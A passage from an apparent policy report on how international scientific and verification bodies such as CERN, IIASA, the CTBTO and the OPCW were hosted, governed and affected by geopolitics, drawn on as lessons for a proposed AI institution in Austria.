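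CERN now has an annual budget of roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs and employs about 2,700 staff. Around 12,000 visiting researchers, whom it calls users, also take part in its experiments. Most of them remain on the payroll of their home university or institute, so CERN's budget covers only part of what the science costs.

CERN uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity in a full year of running, an average of almost 150 megawatts. Demand peaks near 200 megawatts when all the machines are on. It falls during long shutdowns such as the one that began in 2026, when CERN stopped its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, for an upgrade. Most of the power comes from the French grid, with a Swiss connection as a backup. Switzerland, which hosts CERN's seat, would have had trouble powering the machines alone.

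### One laboratory, two hosts

CERN's headquarters agreement is the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955). It gives CERN much the same protections as the IAEA has in Austria, including easy entry for anyone CERN invites, whatever their nationality. It also lets Switzerland take security precautions on terms similar to Austria's.

Article 30 of the agreement is unexpectedly favourable to the host. Either party may ask to revise the agreement, and if they can't agree on changes, either may end it with two years' notice. Austria has no such exit from its agreement with the IAEA. Switzerland could in principle give CERN notice, even though the laboratory's tunnels can't be moved. It has never done so, and the investment in the site gives both sides good reason to settle their disputes.

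By the 1960s CERN needed more land for the Intersecting Storage Rings, a new machine that would collide two beams of protons. The site lay on the French border and had no room left on the Swiss side. In September 1965 France agreed to lease CERN 40 adjoining hectares. France was then in NATO and had tested its first atomic bomb five years earlier.

Monteil (1966) told the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* that CERN's protections on French soil were close to those in Switzerland. Either side could end this agreement too with two years' notice. A separate treaty between the two countries, the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse* (1965), kept CERN's seat in Geneva and applied each country's law on its own side of the border. Each state may also take whatever measures it thinks necessary for its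 security. In an emergency, police investigating an offence on one side may make an arrest on the other, but they must hand the suspect to local officers.

Later machines extended further into France, and most of the Large Hadron Collider's 27-kilometre tunnel lies under French territory. If CERN's independence had depended on Swiss neutrality, this extension should have damaged it, but there is no sign that it did. France, a nuclear-armed member of NATO, gave the same legal guarantees as Switzerland and kept them, and CERN's members went on paying for larger machines there.

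### Why governments could share it

According to Kowarski, atomic energy was the one field of physics that governments would readily fund, but they also insisted on keeping it secret. The founders therefore chose a neighbouring subject, high-energy particle physics, which was close enough to uranium fission to benefit from its prestige but far enough away that no general or company had any immediate use for the results. This was probably the most important decision in CERN's history, and it was unrelated to CERN's location in Geneva.

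The physicists also needed equipment that no single European state, not even France or Britain, would buy. In 1952 the planners put the cost of the first seven years at 120 million Swiss francs, and a few months later they raised the estimate to 130 million. According to Monteil's report, some accelerators cost more than a nation of 50 million people could afford, while the United States and the Soviet Union already had such machines.

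The founders also mostly trusted one another. Eight were NATO members, and West Germany joined the alliance in 1955. The others were neutral Sweden and Switzerland, and Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961 because it was struggling to pay. The United States encouraged the project from outside.

CERN kept to its practice of openness even when its work had great commercial value, and in 1993 it gave the basic software of the World Wide Web to the public. It could do this because its members had not joined to make money from software. A "CERN for AI", by contrast, would start with a technology that companies already sell and armed forces already want.

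### Soviet physicists at CERN

Switzerland had insisted in 1951 that CERN have an open membership, but no member of the Soviet bloc joined during the Cold War. Poland and Turkey, a NATO member, both had observer status by 1966, but Poland became a full member only in 1991. Czechoslovakia and Hungary followed in 1992.

Contacts between scientists were much better. Soviet and American physicists met and worked at CERN throughout the period, and Strasser found that the Swiss foreign ministry liked to cite this as proof of the country's neutrality. CERN also exchanged visitors with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, which the Soviet Union and its allies had founded in 1956. In 1967 CERN agreed to supply equipment for a new accelerator at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, in exchange for time on the machine. The accelerator was then the most powerful in the world,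 and Western European physicists went there to use it.

Switzerland's neutrality may have made the visits to Geneva easier, for instance by sparing Soviet officials the embarrassment of sending people to a NATO capital. But it can't have been essential, because the Serpukhov experiments took place in the Soviet Union, and in 1972 physicists from Dubna took part in one of the first experiments at the American national accelerator laboratory near Chicago. Scientists from hostile blocs were willing to work in each other's countries when the machine was good enough and the subject was harmless.

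### The break with Russia

These ties lasted through the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, but not through the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. In June it said it intended to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse, and it confirmed this in December 2023. The agreements ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November.

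About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes, including several hundred from Dubna, worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024) reported that by September 2024 CERN expected the break to affect some 500 people, and that about 15 Belarusians had already lost their access. Just before the agreement expired, under 350 people were still attached to a Russian institute, most of whom did not live in the Geneva area, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). These counts don't all cover the same group, but the number had clearly fallen a lot before the agreement expired.

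The Council's measure applied to institutes rather than nationalities, so a Russian physicist employed by a German or Italian university could carry on as before. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* quotes the resolution, which makes this explicit. The distinction was of little help to physicists whose jobs and families were in Novosibirsk.

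Opinion inside CERN was divided over the break with Russia. Supporters wanted the laboratory to condemn the war in a way that had consequences. Russian research institutes belong to the state, and in March 2022 the heads of hundreds of Russian universities had signed a statement supporting the invasion. Ukraine was an associate member of CERN, and its scientists could hardly be expected to work beside representatives of the state that was bombing them. Opponents replied that the physicists had not started the war, that many of them disliked it, and that scientific contacts are most useful when governments have stopped talking. They could point to the Cold War, when CERN had kept its Soviet partners through worse nuclear crises.

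The Cold War precedent for keeping ties with Russian scientists is good but not decisive. Neither Czechoslovakia nor Afghanistan belonged to CERN when Soviet troops invaded, so the Council never had to choose between a partner and a country that helped fund the laboratory. However, there is little evidence that excluding physicists put any pressure on Moscow. The strongest argument for the break was that it showed solidarity with Ukraine, but it ended one of the few working connections between Russian and Western science.

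Switzerland's neutrality played no visible part in the decision. The country had already adopted the EU's sanctions, and even if it had refused them, it would have had only one of the 23 votes in the CERN Council at the time. The 1955 agreement obliges Switzerland to admit the people CERN invites, but CERN decides whom to invite. CERN's own neutrality is narrower than Switzerland's reputation suggests. Its convention keeps the laboratory out of military work and its staff free of government orders, but doesn't require the member states to stay impartial in a war.

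The Council decided not to end CERN's separate agreement with JINR in Dubna, though it kept the restrictions it had imposed in March 2022, as CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms. JINR is an international organisation that had 16 member countries at the time of the break, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia. Its charter resembles CERN's, and *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes its declaration that JINR's results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". Although Russia hosts JINR and pays most of its budget, the Council treated the institution separately from the Russian state. A physicist employed at Dubna could therefore still work at CERN in December 2024, while a colleague at an institute in Moscow could not.

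## An East–West research institute near Vienna: IIASA

Unlike CERN, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) had both superpowers as founding members. It opened in 1972 and occupies a former Habsburg palace at Laxenburg, about 15 km from Vienna. Its field, systems analysis, uses mathematical models to study large problems with many interacting parts, such as a country's energy supply. Of all the research bodies in neutral states, IIASA comes closest to a laboratory shared by rivals, although it needed little more than offices and computers.

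### How Laxenburg won

The idea for IIASA came from Washington in 1966. President Lyndon Johnson wanted projects that would "build bridges" to the Soviet bloc, and one of his advisory groups suggested an East–West university in Eastern Europe or Austria. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, traces what followed, mainly from American papers. Johnson gave the task to McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, who by then ran the Ford Foundation. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin.

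The Americans did not want Vienna. People in Western capitals told Bundy's team in 1967 that neutral cities did not have the necessary concentration of researchers, and the White House had no objection to London or Paris. When the team asked American academics in 1969 where they would be willing to work, those who ranked the possible cities put Vienna very low.

In July 1969 the negotiators agreed orally in Moscow that the institute would have a Soviet chairman, an American director and a home in the United Kingdom. The Soviet side was willing for a time to put a joint institute in a NATO country, which suggests that it preferred a neutral host but did not insist on one. The agreement on Britain did not last. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, took over the talks under President Nixon, and a member of his team said that Handler never knew of the agreement. By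 May 1970 the Soviets were pressing for Vienna. They liked its proximity, low cost of living, tax treatment and even the rarity of strikes, as well as its neutrality.

Britain, France, Italy and West Germany also offered to host the institute, but by October 1971 only France and Austria remained in contention. The French proposed Fontainebleau, a former royal palace that NATO had recently vacated. Howard Raiffa, the Harvard decision theorist who became the institute's first director, recalled in IIASA's *Founding of institute* that the rooms were gorgeous but the French would not allow blackboards, computers or a library in them. France withdrew the palace as the estimated renovation cost rose, and in September 1972 a divided working group chose Laxenburg.

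Austria won the institute, as it had won the IAEA, largely because it tried harder than its rivals. McDonald gives two reasons for the choice. Austrian government money made Laxenburg much cheaper than a French site, and Austria offered exemptions from taxes and customs duties. France could match those exemptions only through a formal agreement between governments, which the United States and West Germany refused to sign because an East German body would be among the members.

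### Members that were not governments

East Germany had been the main obstacle from the start. Washington and Bonn did not recognise it as a state, and Moscow wanted to raise its standing. In June 1968 the Soviets, Poles and East Germans stayed away from a planning meeting at the University of Sussex. They blamed tension in Berlin, but Gvishiani later explained that the question of East German participation had become too prominent.

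The negotiators solved the problem by making the institute non-governmental. Its members would be academies of science and similar bodies rather than states, so an American scientist could sit beside an East German one without implying that Washington recognised East Germany. The arrangement also kept the Soviet foreign ministry largely out of the project, which gave Gvishiani more freedom.

IIASA's nongovernmental status was partly a fiction, since governments were going to pay for it. Raiffa admitted in IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years* that the meaning of "nongovernmental" was "not very clear". American money went from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, to IIASA through the private National Academy of Sciences. At a "completely informal and unofficial" meeting in London in 1970, all four negotiators confirmed for the record that they could speak for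 their governments.

Twelve organisations founded the institute in London in October 1972. They came from the United States, the Soviet Union, six Western-aligned countries (including Japan) and four Soviet allies. The voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto. The American and Soviet members would each pay a third of a $3 million budget, and the other ten would pay about $100,000 each. Gvishiani became chairman of the Council, and Raiffa became director, with control over hiring. English was the only official language. When the Soviet delegate began to speak in Russian at the first Council meeting, Gvishiani interrupted him and asked him to try English.

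IIASA's non-governmental form makes its legal privileges less secure than the IAEA's, which rest on a treaty. IIASA is an association under Austrian law, and its privileges depend on legislation that the Austrian parliament can change.

### Harmless subjects and an open office

Both sides agreed very early to keep to peaceful subjects, but took longer to agree on the kind of research. The Soviets wanted to develop methods, while the West wanted to apply them to real problems. Raiffa did both, and chose applied problems with a long time horizon because governments were less likely to interfere with them. The Council was even more cautious. In 1974 it rejected a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining because the subject was too close to the ongoing negotiations on the law of the sea.

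IIASA also did no confidential research, so that spies would find nothing worth stealing. Raiffa kept no secret files and never locked his office. An AI laboratory that held the weights of a frontier model could not operate this openly.

IIASA's largest programme of the 1970s was on energy, and other groups worked on water, farming and forest pests. The American demographer James Vaupel and the Soviet mathematician Anatoli Yashin met at Laxenburg in 1981. They wrote at least 13 papers there on populations made up of dissimilar groups, and kept working together after they left.

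Computing was more sensitive, and Austria's neutrality did not exempt the institute from American export controls. For part of the Cold War the only direct computer link between Moscow and Washington ran through the palace, according to IIASA's *From Cold War bridge to global mediator* (2026). In 1970 the Soviets had hinted that they might join only if the institute were exempt from the American embargo on computer exports to their country. The Americans ignored the hint and the Soviets did not pursue it. IIASA rearranged its international computer connections during the 1980s, and in 1989 two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories came to inspect its systems. American officials also clarified which export and re-export restrictions applied to its equipment.

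### RAINS and acid rain

The clearest case of governments using IIASA's work is RAINS, a computer model of acid rain. Sulphur dioxide from power stations can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid, so a country may suffer mostly from its neighbours' pollution. RAINS began with each country's energy use and estimated its emissions. It then worked out where they would land:

acid deposition at a place = the sum, over all countries, of (emissions × the fraction that lands there) + background deposition

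The model compared the result with the amount of acid that the local soil and water could absorb without lasting damage. It also included the cost of cleaner fuels and filters in each country, so it could search for the cheapest set of cuts across Europe that would meet a chosen target. That set usually required larger cuts in some countries than in others, because a tonne of sulphur does more harm, or costs less to remove, in some places.

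From 1986 the UN's economic commission for Europe, whose members came from both blocs, used the RAINS model as the main scientific support for its negotiations on air pollution. Negotiators could argue about targets using a shared model, and neither bloc had to accept one that the other had built alone. This is probably the best argument for a joint institute. The successor model, GAINS, is still in use, and IIASA's *Annual report 2022* (2023) describes its work on the European Union's clean-air policy.

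McDonald considers IIASA a success at bringing scientists together but found little evidence that the understanding they gained there regularly reached policymakers. RAINS was something of an exception. Solly Zuckerman, the British government scientist who had chaired the planning effort, was harsher than McDonald, writing in 1988 that there was "little to boast about" in East–West understanding.

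### The American withdrawal of 1982

IIASA depended on the American and Soviet governments, which had both wanted it in 1972. In 1981 the new Reagan administration shifted American policy towards the Soviet Union from cooperation to pressure. It proposed halving the budget of the National Science Foundation's international division, and the division then chose to stop funding IIASA. The stated reasons were other spending priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and the poor quality of the institute's research.

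Suspicion of espionage made matters worse. In 1981 the British magazine *Now!* alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, was involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it but resigned at once and went home. Over the years, colleagues suspected several other people from both East and West. McDonald thinks the Soviet and East European suspects were mostly there to watch their compatriots.

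Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from the next budget, this time also citing national security. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the classified evidence and still wanted to stay in IIASA. In March 1982 George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, told the Academy that the withdrawal was final. He cited Soviet "abuse of the Institute", the lack of reciprocity, and martial law in Poland, which had nothing to do with IIASA. The Academy left at the end of the year.

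In the late 1990s, people who knew the classified record still disagreed about it. Some thought it fully justified the US withdrawal from IIASA, while others called it an embarrassment to American intelligence. But the US government did not mention security when it first cut funding, so spying was probably not the original cause.

Because IIASA was non-governmental and the US government had never been a member, the government could stop paying but could not take the country out. Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society near Boston, which took over the membership on 1 January 1983. For the first year, it raised $1.15 million from private sources, 57 percent of what the American member owed. In Britain, the Royal Society also withdrew, and the engineering academy willing to replace it could not find the money, so British membership lapsed.

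The Soviet Union almost left too, since many officials saw no reason to pay if the Americans did not. The leadership had already decided to withdraw when Gvishiani organised a lobbying campaign that eventually won over Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, soon to become Soviet leader. The Soviet member kept paying its 1982 dues of $1.92 million a year. Austria had little influence on these events. A leader of the American rescue effort briefed the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, but the institute's survival depended on decisions in Washington, Boston and Moscow.

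From 1984 the US government was willing to support individual projects, though the reviews, which included a security check, took over a year. Full support returned only after President George H. W. Bush took office in 1989, when the rivalry that had made a neutral meeting place desirable was nearly over. Bush wanted international research on climate change, and the American Academy was threatening to give up the membership unless the government paid. Security officials had also lost interest in IIASA as the Cold War ended.

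### Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, IIASA kept both the Russian and Ukrainian academies as members with seats on its Council. ALLEA, the European federation of academies, suspended the Russian Academy of Sciences, and CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes. IIASA organised the *Vienna Statement on Science Diplomacy* (2022), a call for continued scientific cooperation that more than 200 prominent people endorsed. The institute also acknowledged that the war had direct financial consequences because both countries were members.

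CERN and IIASA are both based in neutral countries but treated Russia in opposite ways, which their membership explains better than their location. Most of CERN's members are NATO states that support Ukraine, while IIASA's Council also includes China, India, Iran and Vietnam.

At the end of 2025 the institute had 19 members, according to IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They included the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel, which had fought each other that June. Russians were still one of the largest national groups on the staff. The institute had counted 23 members in 2022. Of the four no longer counted, three were observers or prospective members, and the only full member was Brazil, which left in 2024.

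Money is a bigger problem. Membership contributions fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, and the institute ran a deficit in both years. Contracts and grants now provide 71 percent of its income. In both 2022 and 2025, IIASA ranked disruption from outside financial and political decisions as its greatest risk. A similar disruption nearly closed it in 1982.

Some scientists still see the institute as a model. American and Chinese researchers, worried about weakening ties between their countries, cited IIASA in *Nature* as an example of the "safe zones" that science needs. China agreed to double its contribution from 2026. That will help the budget but also make the institute more dependent on one of today's two main rivals, much as it relied on Soviet dues after the American government stopped paying.

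## The nuclear test-ban organization in Vienna

The Austrian government's second model for its AI centre, besides the IAEA, is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). It has its offices in the same Vienna complex as the IAEA and monitors the whole planet for nuclear explosions. Its treaty has never entered into force, so the organization is legally still a Preparatory Commission, although since about 2000 it has been doing much of the work it was meant to prepare for.

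### A treaty that is not in force

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Diplomats negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, but the talks ended in August 1996 without consensus. The UN General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, describes this as an unusual route for a disarmament treaty. The text names Vienna as the organization's seat.

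The treaty takes effect only when it has been ratified by 44 listed states, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. It remains a signatory.

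The difficulty was with the test-ban treaty itself, not the choice of Vienna. India objected that the treaty let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, and many of the American senators who voted against it in 1999 doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

The signatories set up the Preparatory Commission in November 1996 so that the monitoring system would be ready when the treaty took effect. They pay for it through assessed contributions, and all of them can receive its data whether or not they have ratified the treaty. The United States and China, for example, use the system but have only signed the treaty.

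### Four kinds of sensor

When complete, the monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. About 90 percent are already running (CTBTO, *The International Monitoring System*). The treaty fixes the type and location of every station (Physics Today, *A new era of nuclear test verification*, 2014), so the staff in Vienna cannot add one next to a country they suspect.

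| Method | Planned stations | What the stations measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Vibrations in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 (40 also detect noble gases) | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. Primary stations send data continuously, and auxiliary stations send it when analysts in Vienna request it. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce a strong first wave and relatively weak surface waves. Analysts can also use depth to rule out an explosion, since a source 50 km down is too deep to be a buried bomb.

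Sound travels so well in seawater that 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough for all the oceans. Infrasound stations pick up explosions in the atmosphere. But none of these three methods can prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large load of conventional explosive makes similar waves. Analysts need the radionuclide stations to prove that. These stations draw air through filters and measure the radioactivity of the particles they trap. Half of the stations also look for radioactive xenon, a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything and so can seep up through rock from a sealed underground test. The 16 laboratories analyse samples that need a closer look.

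The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre at the Vienna headquarters. The centre forwards the raw data at once to the member states, and its computers search for signals from different stations that could have come from the same event. They rely on a simple relation:

arrival time at a station = time of the event + travel time from the event to the station

Computers look for the time and place of the event that best fit the arrival times at all the stations, given roughly how fast waves move through the earth. Working out a latitude, a longitude and a starting time from arrival times alone takes at least three stations. The CTBTO explains that the treaty also requires data from three stations before the centre lists an event.

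Analysts then check the computer's results and send the member states a corrected bulletin. Each government decides for itself whether anyone has broken the treaty, whereas at the IAEA the Board votes on whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement.

### North Korea, October 2006

North Korea's first nuclear test was the first real trial of the monitoring network. The government announced on 3 October 2006 that it would test a weapon, and did so on 9 October. Most estimates put the explosion below one kiloton, the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Only about 60 percent of the network was operating at the time.

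More than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion, including one as far away as South America. According to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*, the signatories had an automatic estimate of the time, place and magnitude in less than two hours. Analysts then worked to the deadlines that the treaty would impose if it were in force, and distributed a detailed analysis on 11 October. They had narrowed the location to well under 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty would let inspectors search.

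They still needed evidence that the explosion was nuclear. Only ten of the 40 planned noble-gas stations were working, and none was near North Korea. Models of the winds suggested that any gas would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada, about 7,500 km away. Two weeks after the test, the station there measured a raised level of xenon-133, a radioactive form of the gas that loses half its atoms about every 5.2 days:

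share of the xenon left after 14 days = (1/2)^(14 ÷ 5.2) ≈ 0.15

About 85 percent of the xenon had decayed by then, and winds had spread the rest across the Pacific. Canadian scientists also had to rule out a nuclear laboratory in Ontario that regularly released the same gas.

In its 2008 account, the CTBTO wrote only that the reading was consistent with a release from North Korea. Its later page, *DPRK nuclear tests*, treats the reading as confirmation. The stronger wording seems fair, given the Canadian work and North Korea's announcement. But the announcement made the explosion easier to identify than a secret one would have been, because the analysts knew what they were looking for. The network went on to detect all five of North Korea's later declared tests, the last in 2017.

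### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

Neutral and non-aligned states had been working on how to verify a test ban long before Vienna became the seat. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, scientists from both blocs discussed a network of 160 to 170 land-based control posts. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the posts would have identified about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet Union expected to number about 20 a year and the United States about 100. The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory, but the United States did not trust a ban without them.

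On 16 April 1962, eight members of the Geneva disarmament committee that belonged to neither bloc offered a compromise. They were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). Sweden was the only European neutral among them. Their joint memorandum proposed a monitoring system built on existing national observation posts, with new posts if the parties agreed. An international commission of scientists would process the data and report on any suspicious event. If the commission could not tell what had happened, it would consult the state concerned about further steps, which might include a visit to the site ("verification in loco").

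Both superpowers accepted the memorandum as a basis for talks and then disagreed about what it meant. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, argued that no state had to admit inspectors because the memorandum said only that states "could invite" the commission to visit, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962). The American delegate, Arthur Dean, cited another passage, which obliged states to give the commission the facts it needed. He argued that this duty included accepting an inspection, according to the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-First Meeting* (1962).

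Dean also opposed a commission made up only of scientists from non-aligned countries. He wanted the nuclear powers to have representatives on it because its findings could have serious political consequences. The United States was willing to discuss the neutrals' proposal in Geneva, but would not let them judge the evidence by themselves. This is one of the clearest signs of how far a great power will trust neutrals.

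The American delegation was less interested in the memorandum than it appeared. It described its tactics in a confidential message to Washington in May 1962, the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. The delegation had avoided accepting anything that conflicted with existing American policy, while giving the impression that it was seriously exploring the eight-nation plan. It had also discouraged the eight nations from saying what they meant by turning the debate into a quarrel over the text. The eight had left the text vague to help the two sides agree, but this made it easy for each side to claim their support.

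In 1963 the powers settled for a partial treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, so the powers no longer needed to agree on inspections. The memorandum had not led to a full ban, but today's system closely resembles its plan for stations in many countries and a shared scientific centre.

### Sweden and the Group of Scientific Experts

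Sweden's later contribution was more practical. Seismologists from several countries met in Geneva in July 1973, and two young researchers at the Swedish defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left convinced that occasional meetings would never lead to a working system. They wanted a permanent group with an official mandate. Sweden submitted papers on the idea in March 1976, and in July the disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts, which met for 20 years. According to Console, an Italian member of the group, its first chairman was the Swede Ulf Ericsson, and Dahlman took over after Ericsson died in 1982.

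The group worked only on seismology and left the politics of a ban to the diplomats. It first designed a system for sharing data in which every station would routinely report a few figures for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. If an event looked interesting, other countries could ask for the full recording, which was far too large to send every day. In the early trials of 1978, analysts read the figures off the seismograms by eye and sent them by telex over weather services' circuits.

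Three large tests followed, mostly using natural earthquakes. In 1984 the participants exchanged mainly the short reports. In 1991 they added full recordings and compared results from four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The third test ran from January 1995 to February 2000 and tried out a single centre, also in Arlington. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events. The centre then passed its software to Vienna in stages, finishing in early 2002.

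Sweden's neutrality probably made it easier for Moscow to accept Swedish chairmen. But the group's scientific secretary came from Norway, a NATO member, and the prototype of the Vienna data centre spent five years in the United States. Sweden mainly provided two decades of expert work on a treaty that nobody was close to signing for most of that time. By the time governments wanted a test ban, the group had tested much of the system for verifying one.

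### What the network could not settle in 2026

The CTBTO cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of a future Executive Council would have to approve each inspection. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia. Some teams played the inspectors and others the inspected state, and the organisers planted the evidence. The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, confirmed in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that Russians took part even though their country had withdrawn its ratification.

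A real dispute that year showed why inspections matter. In February the United States accused China of having carried out a very small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Floyd replied on 6 February that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Eleven days later he said in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can reliably identify an explosion, and Floyd said that the data alone could not show what had caused them.

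*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA, places the recorded events well over 100 km from China's old test site at Lop Nur. That counts somewhat against the American claim, although the locations of such weak events are uncertain. China denied the accusation. Inspectors might have settled the matter, but neither country has ratified the treaty that would allow them in.

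The network also depends on the governments that host its stations, because the CTBTO cannot force them to keep the stations connected. The US State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

No state is openly testing, but the moratorium is weaker than it was. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, said in a speech published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that President Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites while the treaty is not in force.

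The organization is also short of money. According to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026), the European Union expressed concern in August 2026 about the organization's "zero nominal growth" budget, which stays the same each year while inflation reduces what it buys. The EU also urged states behind on their contributions to pay.

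### What the design asks of Austria

The CTBTO is easy to host. It needs offices, reliable power and communications, visas for delegates and experts, and the usual immunities. Its data flow is also modest. Console puts it at 36 gigabytes a day, or about 3.3 megabits per second on average, which is less than many households use to stream a film.

The Vienna headquarters also holds few secrets worth stealing, because its data centre shares its data with all the signatories. Governments have some protection against interference too, because they can run their own analysis if they distrust Vienna's, and the stations sign their data digitally so that governments can check whether anyone has altered it on the way. An AI body could copy this arrangement only if it could collect its evidence from a distance and share it as widely.

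Austria hosts the organization and also campaigns for a test ban. In October 2026 its foreign ministry co-organised the New York briefing at which Kimball spoke in support of the test-ban treaty. Austria is therefore not neutral on nuclear testing, but Russian experts still went to Namibia a month later.

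## Hosts that were not neutral: The Hague and Kazakhstan

Every institution described so far has its seat in a neutral country, so we cannot tell from them whether an institution needs a neutral host. The Netherlands and Kazakhstan are better tests because both belong to military alliances. The Netherlands, a founding member of NATO, hosts the world's chemical weapons inspectorate and the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Kazakhstan, a member of the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization, stores a reserve of uranium for the IAEA.

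### How The Hague won the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, possession and use of these weapons. Diplomats negotiated the convention in Geneva, which competed with The Hague and Vienna to host the new organisation. The Dutch ambassador in London gave the Foreign Office a paper on The Hague's candidature on 26 November 1991, according to Hansard (1992), the official record of the British Parliament. Austria's foreign minister delivered a paper on Vienna's candidature on 3 February 1992, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved.

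The negotiators chose The Hague later that year and named it in the treaty. It isn't clear why, though the city already had the International Court of Justice and a government that wanted to host more institutions. The Hague is in a NATO country and was chosen over two neutral cities with long experience of disarmament talks, but this didn't stop any great power from joining. The convention came into force in April 1997 and now has 193 members, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. The best-known states outside it are Israel, Egypt and North Korea, which have stayed out because of their own security concerns, not the location of the headquarters.

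The comparison with the IAEA is weaker because The Hague was chosen in 1992, when Washington and Moscow were on unusually good terms and a host's alliances mattered less than they had in 1956. Governments choosing a seat for an AI inspectorate today would face conditions closer to those of the 1950s. But Russia has stayed in the OPCW even though relations later collapsed and it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council in 2023.

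### Seventy thousand tonnes of poison

A state that joins the convention must declare its chemical weapons, where it keeps them and where it made them. Inspectors visit the sites to check the declaration and seal the stocks. The state then destroys the weapons at its own expense, usually by burning the chemicals or neutralising them with other chemicals, while inspectors watch and count. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, because many weapons ingredients have civilian uses.

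Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last chemical munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) then confirmed that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. The US broadcaster VOA noted that no international body had previously verified the destruction of a whole category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

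Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 and gave up the chemical weapons it had declared, but a joint UN-OPCW investigation found that its forces used the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Like the IAEA in Iraq, the OPCW was much better at checking declarations than at finding omissions.

Even so, this is a better record of disarmament than any institution in Vienna has. The Netherlands can't take much credit for it, because the two main owners had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and the work took place in Kentucky and the Volga region. The Dutch supplied the headquarters and the immunities, under a *Headquarters Agreement* broadly similar to Austria's with the IAEA. A neutral host could have done this equally well, but evidently the host did not have to be neutral.

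### The removal of José Bustani

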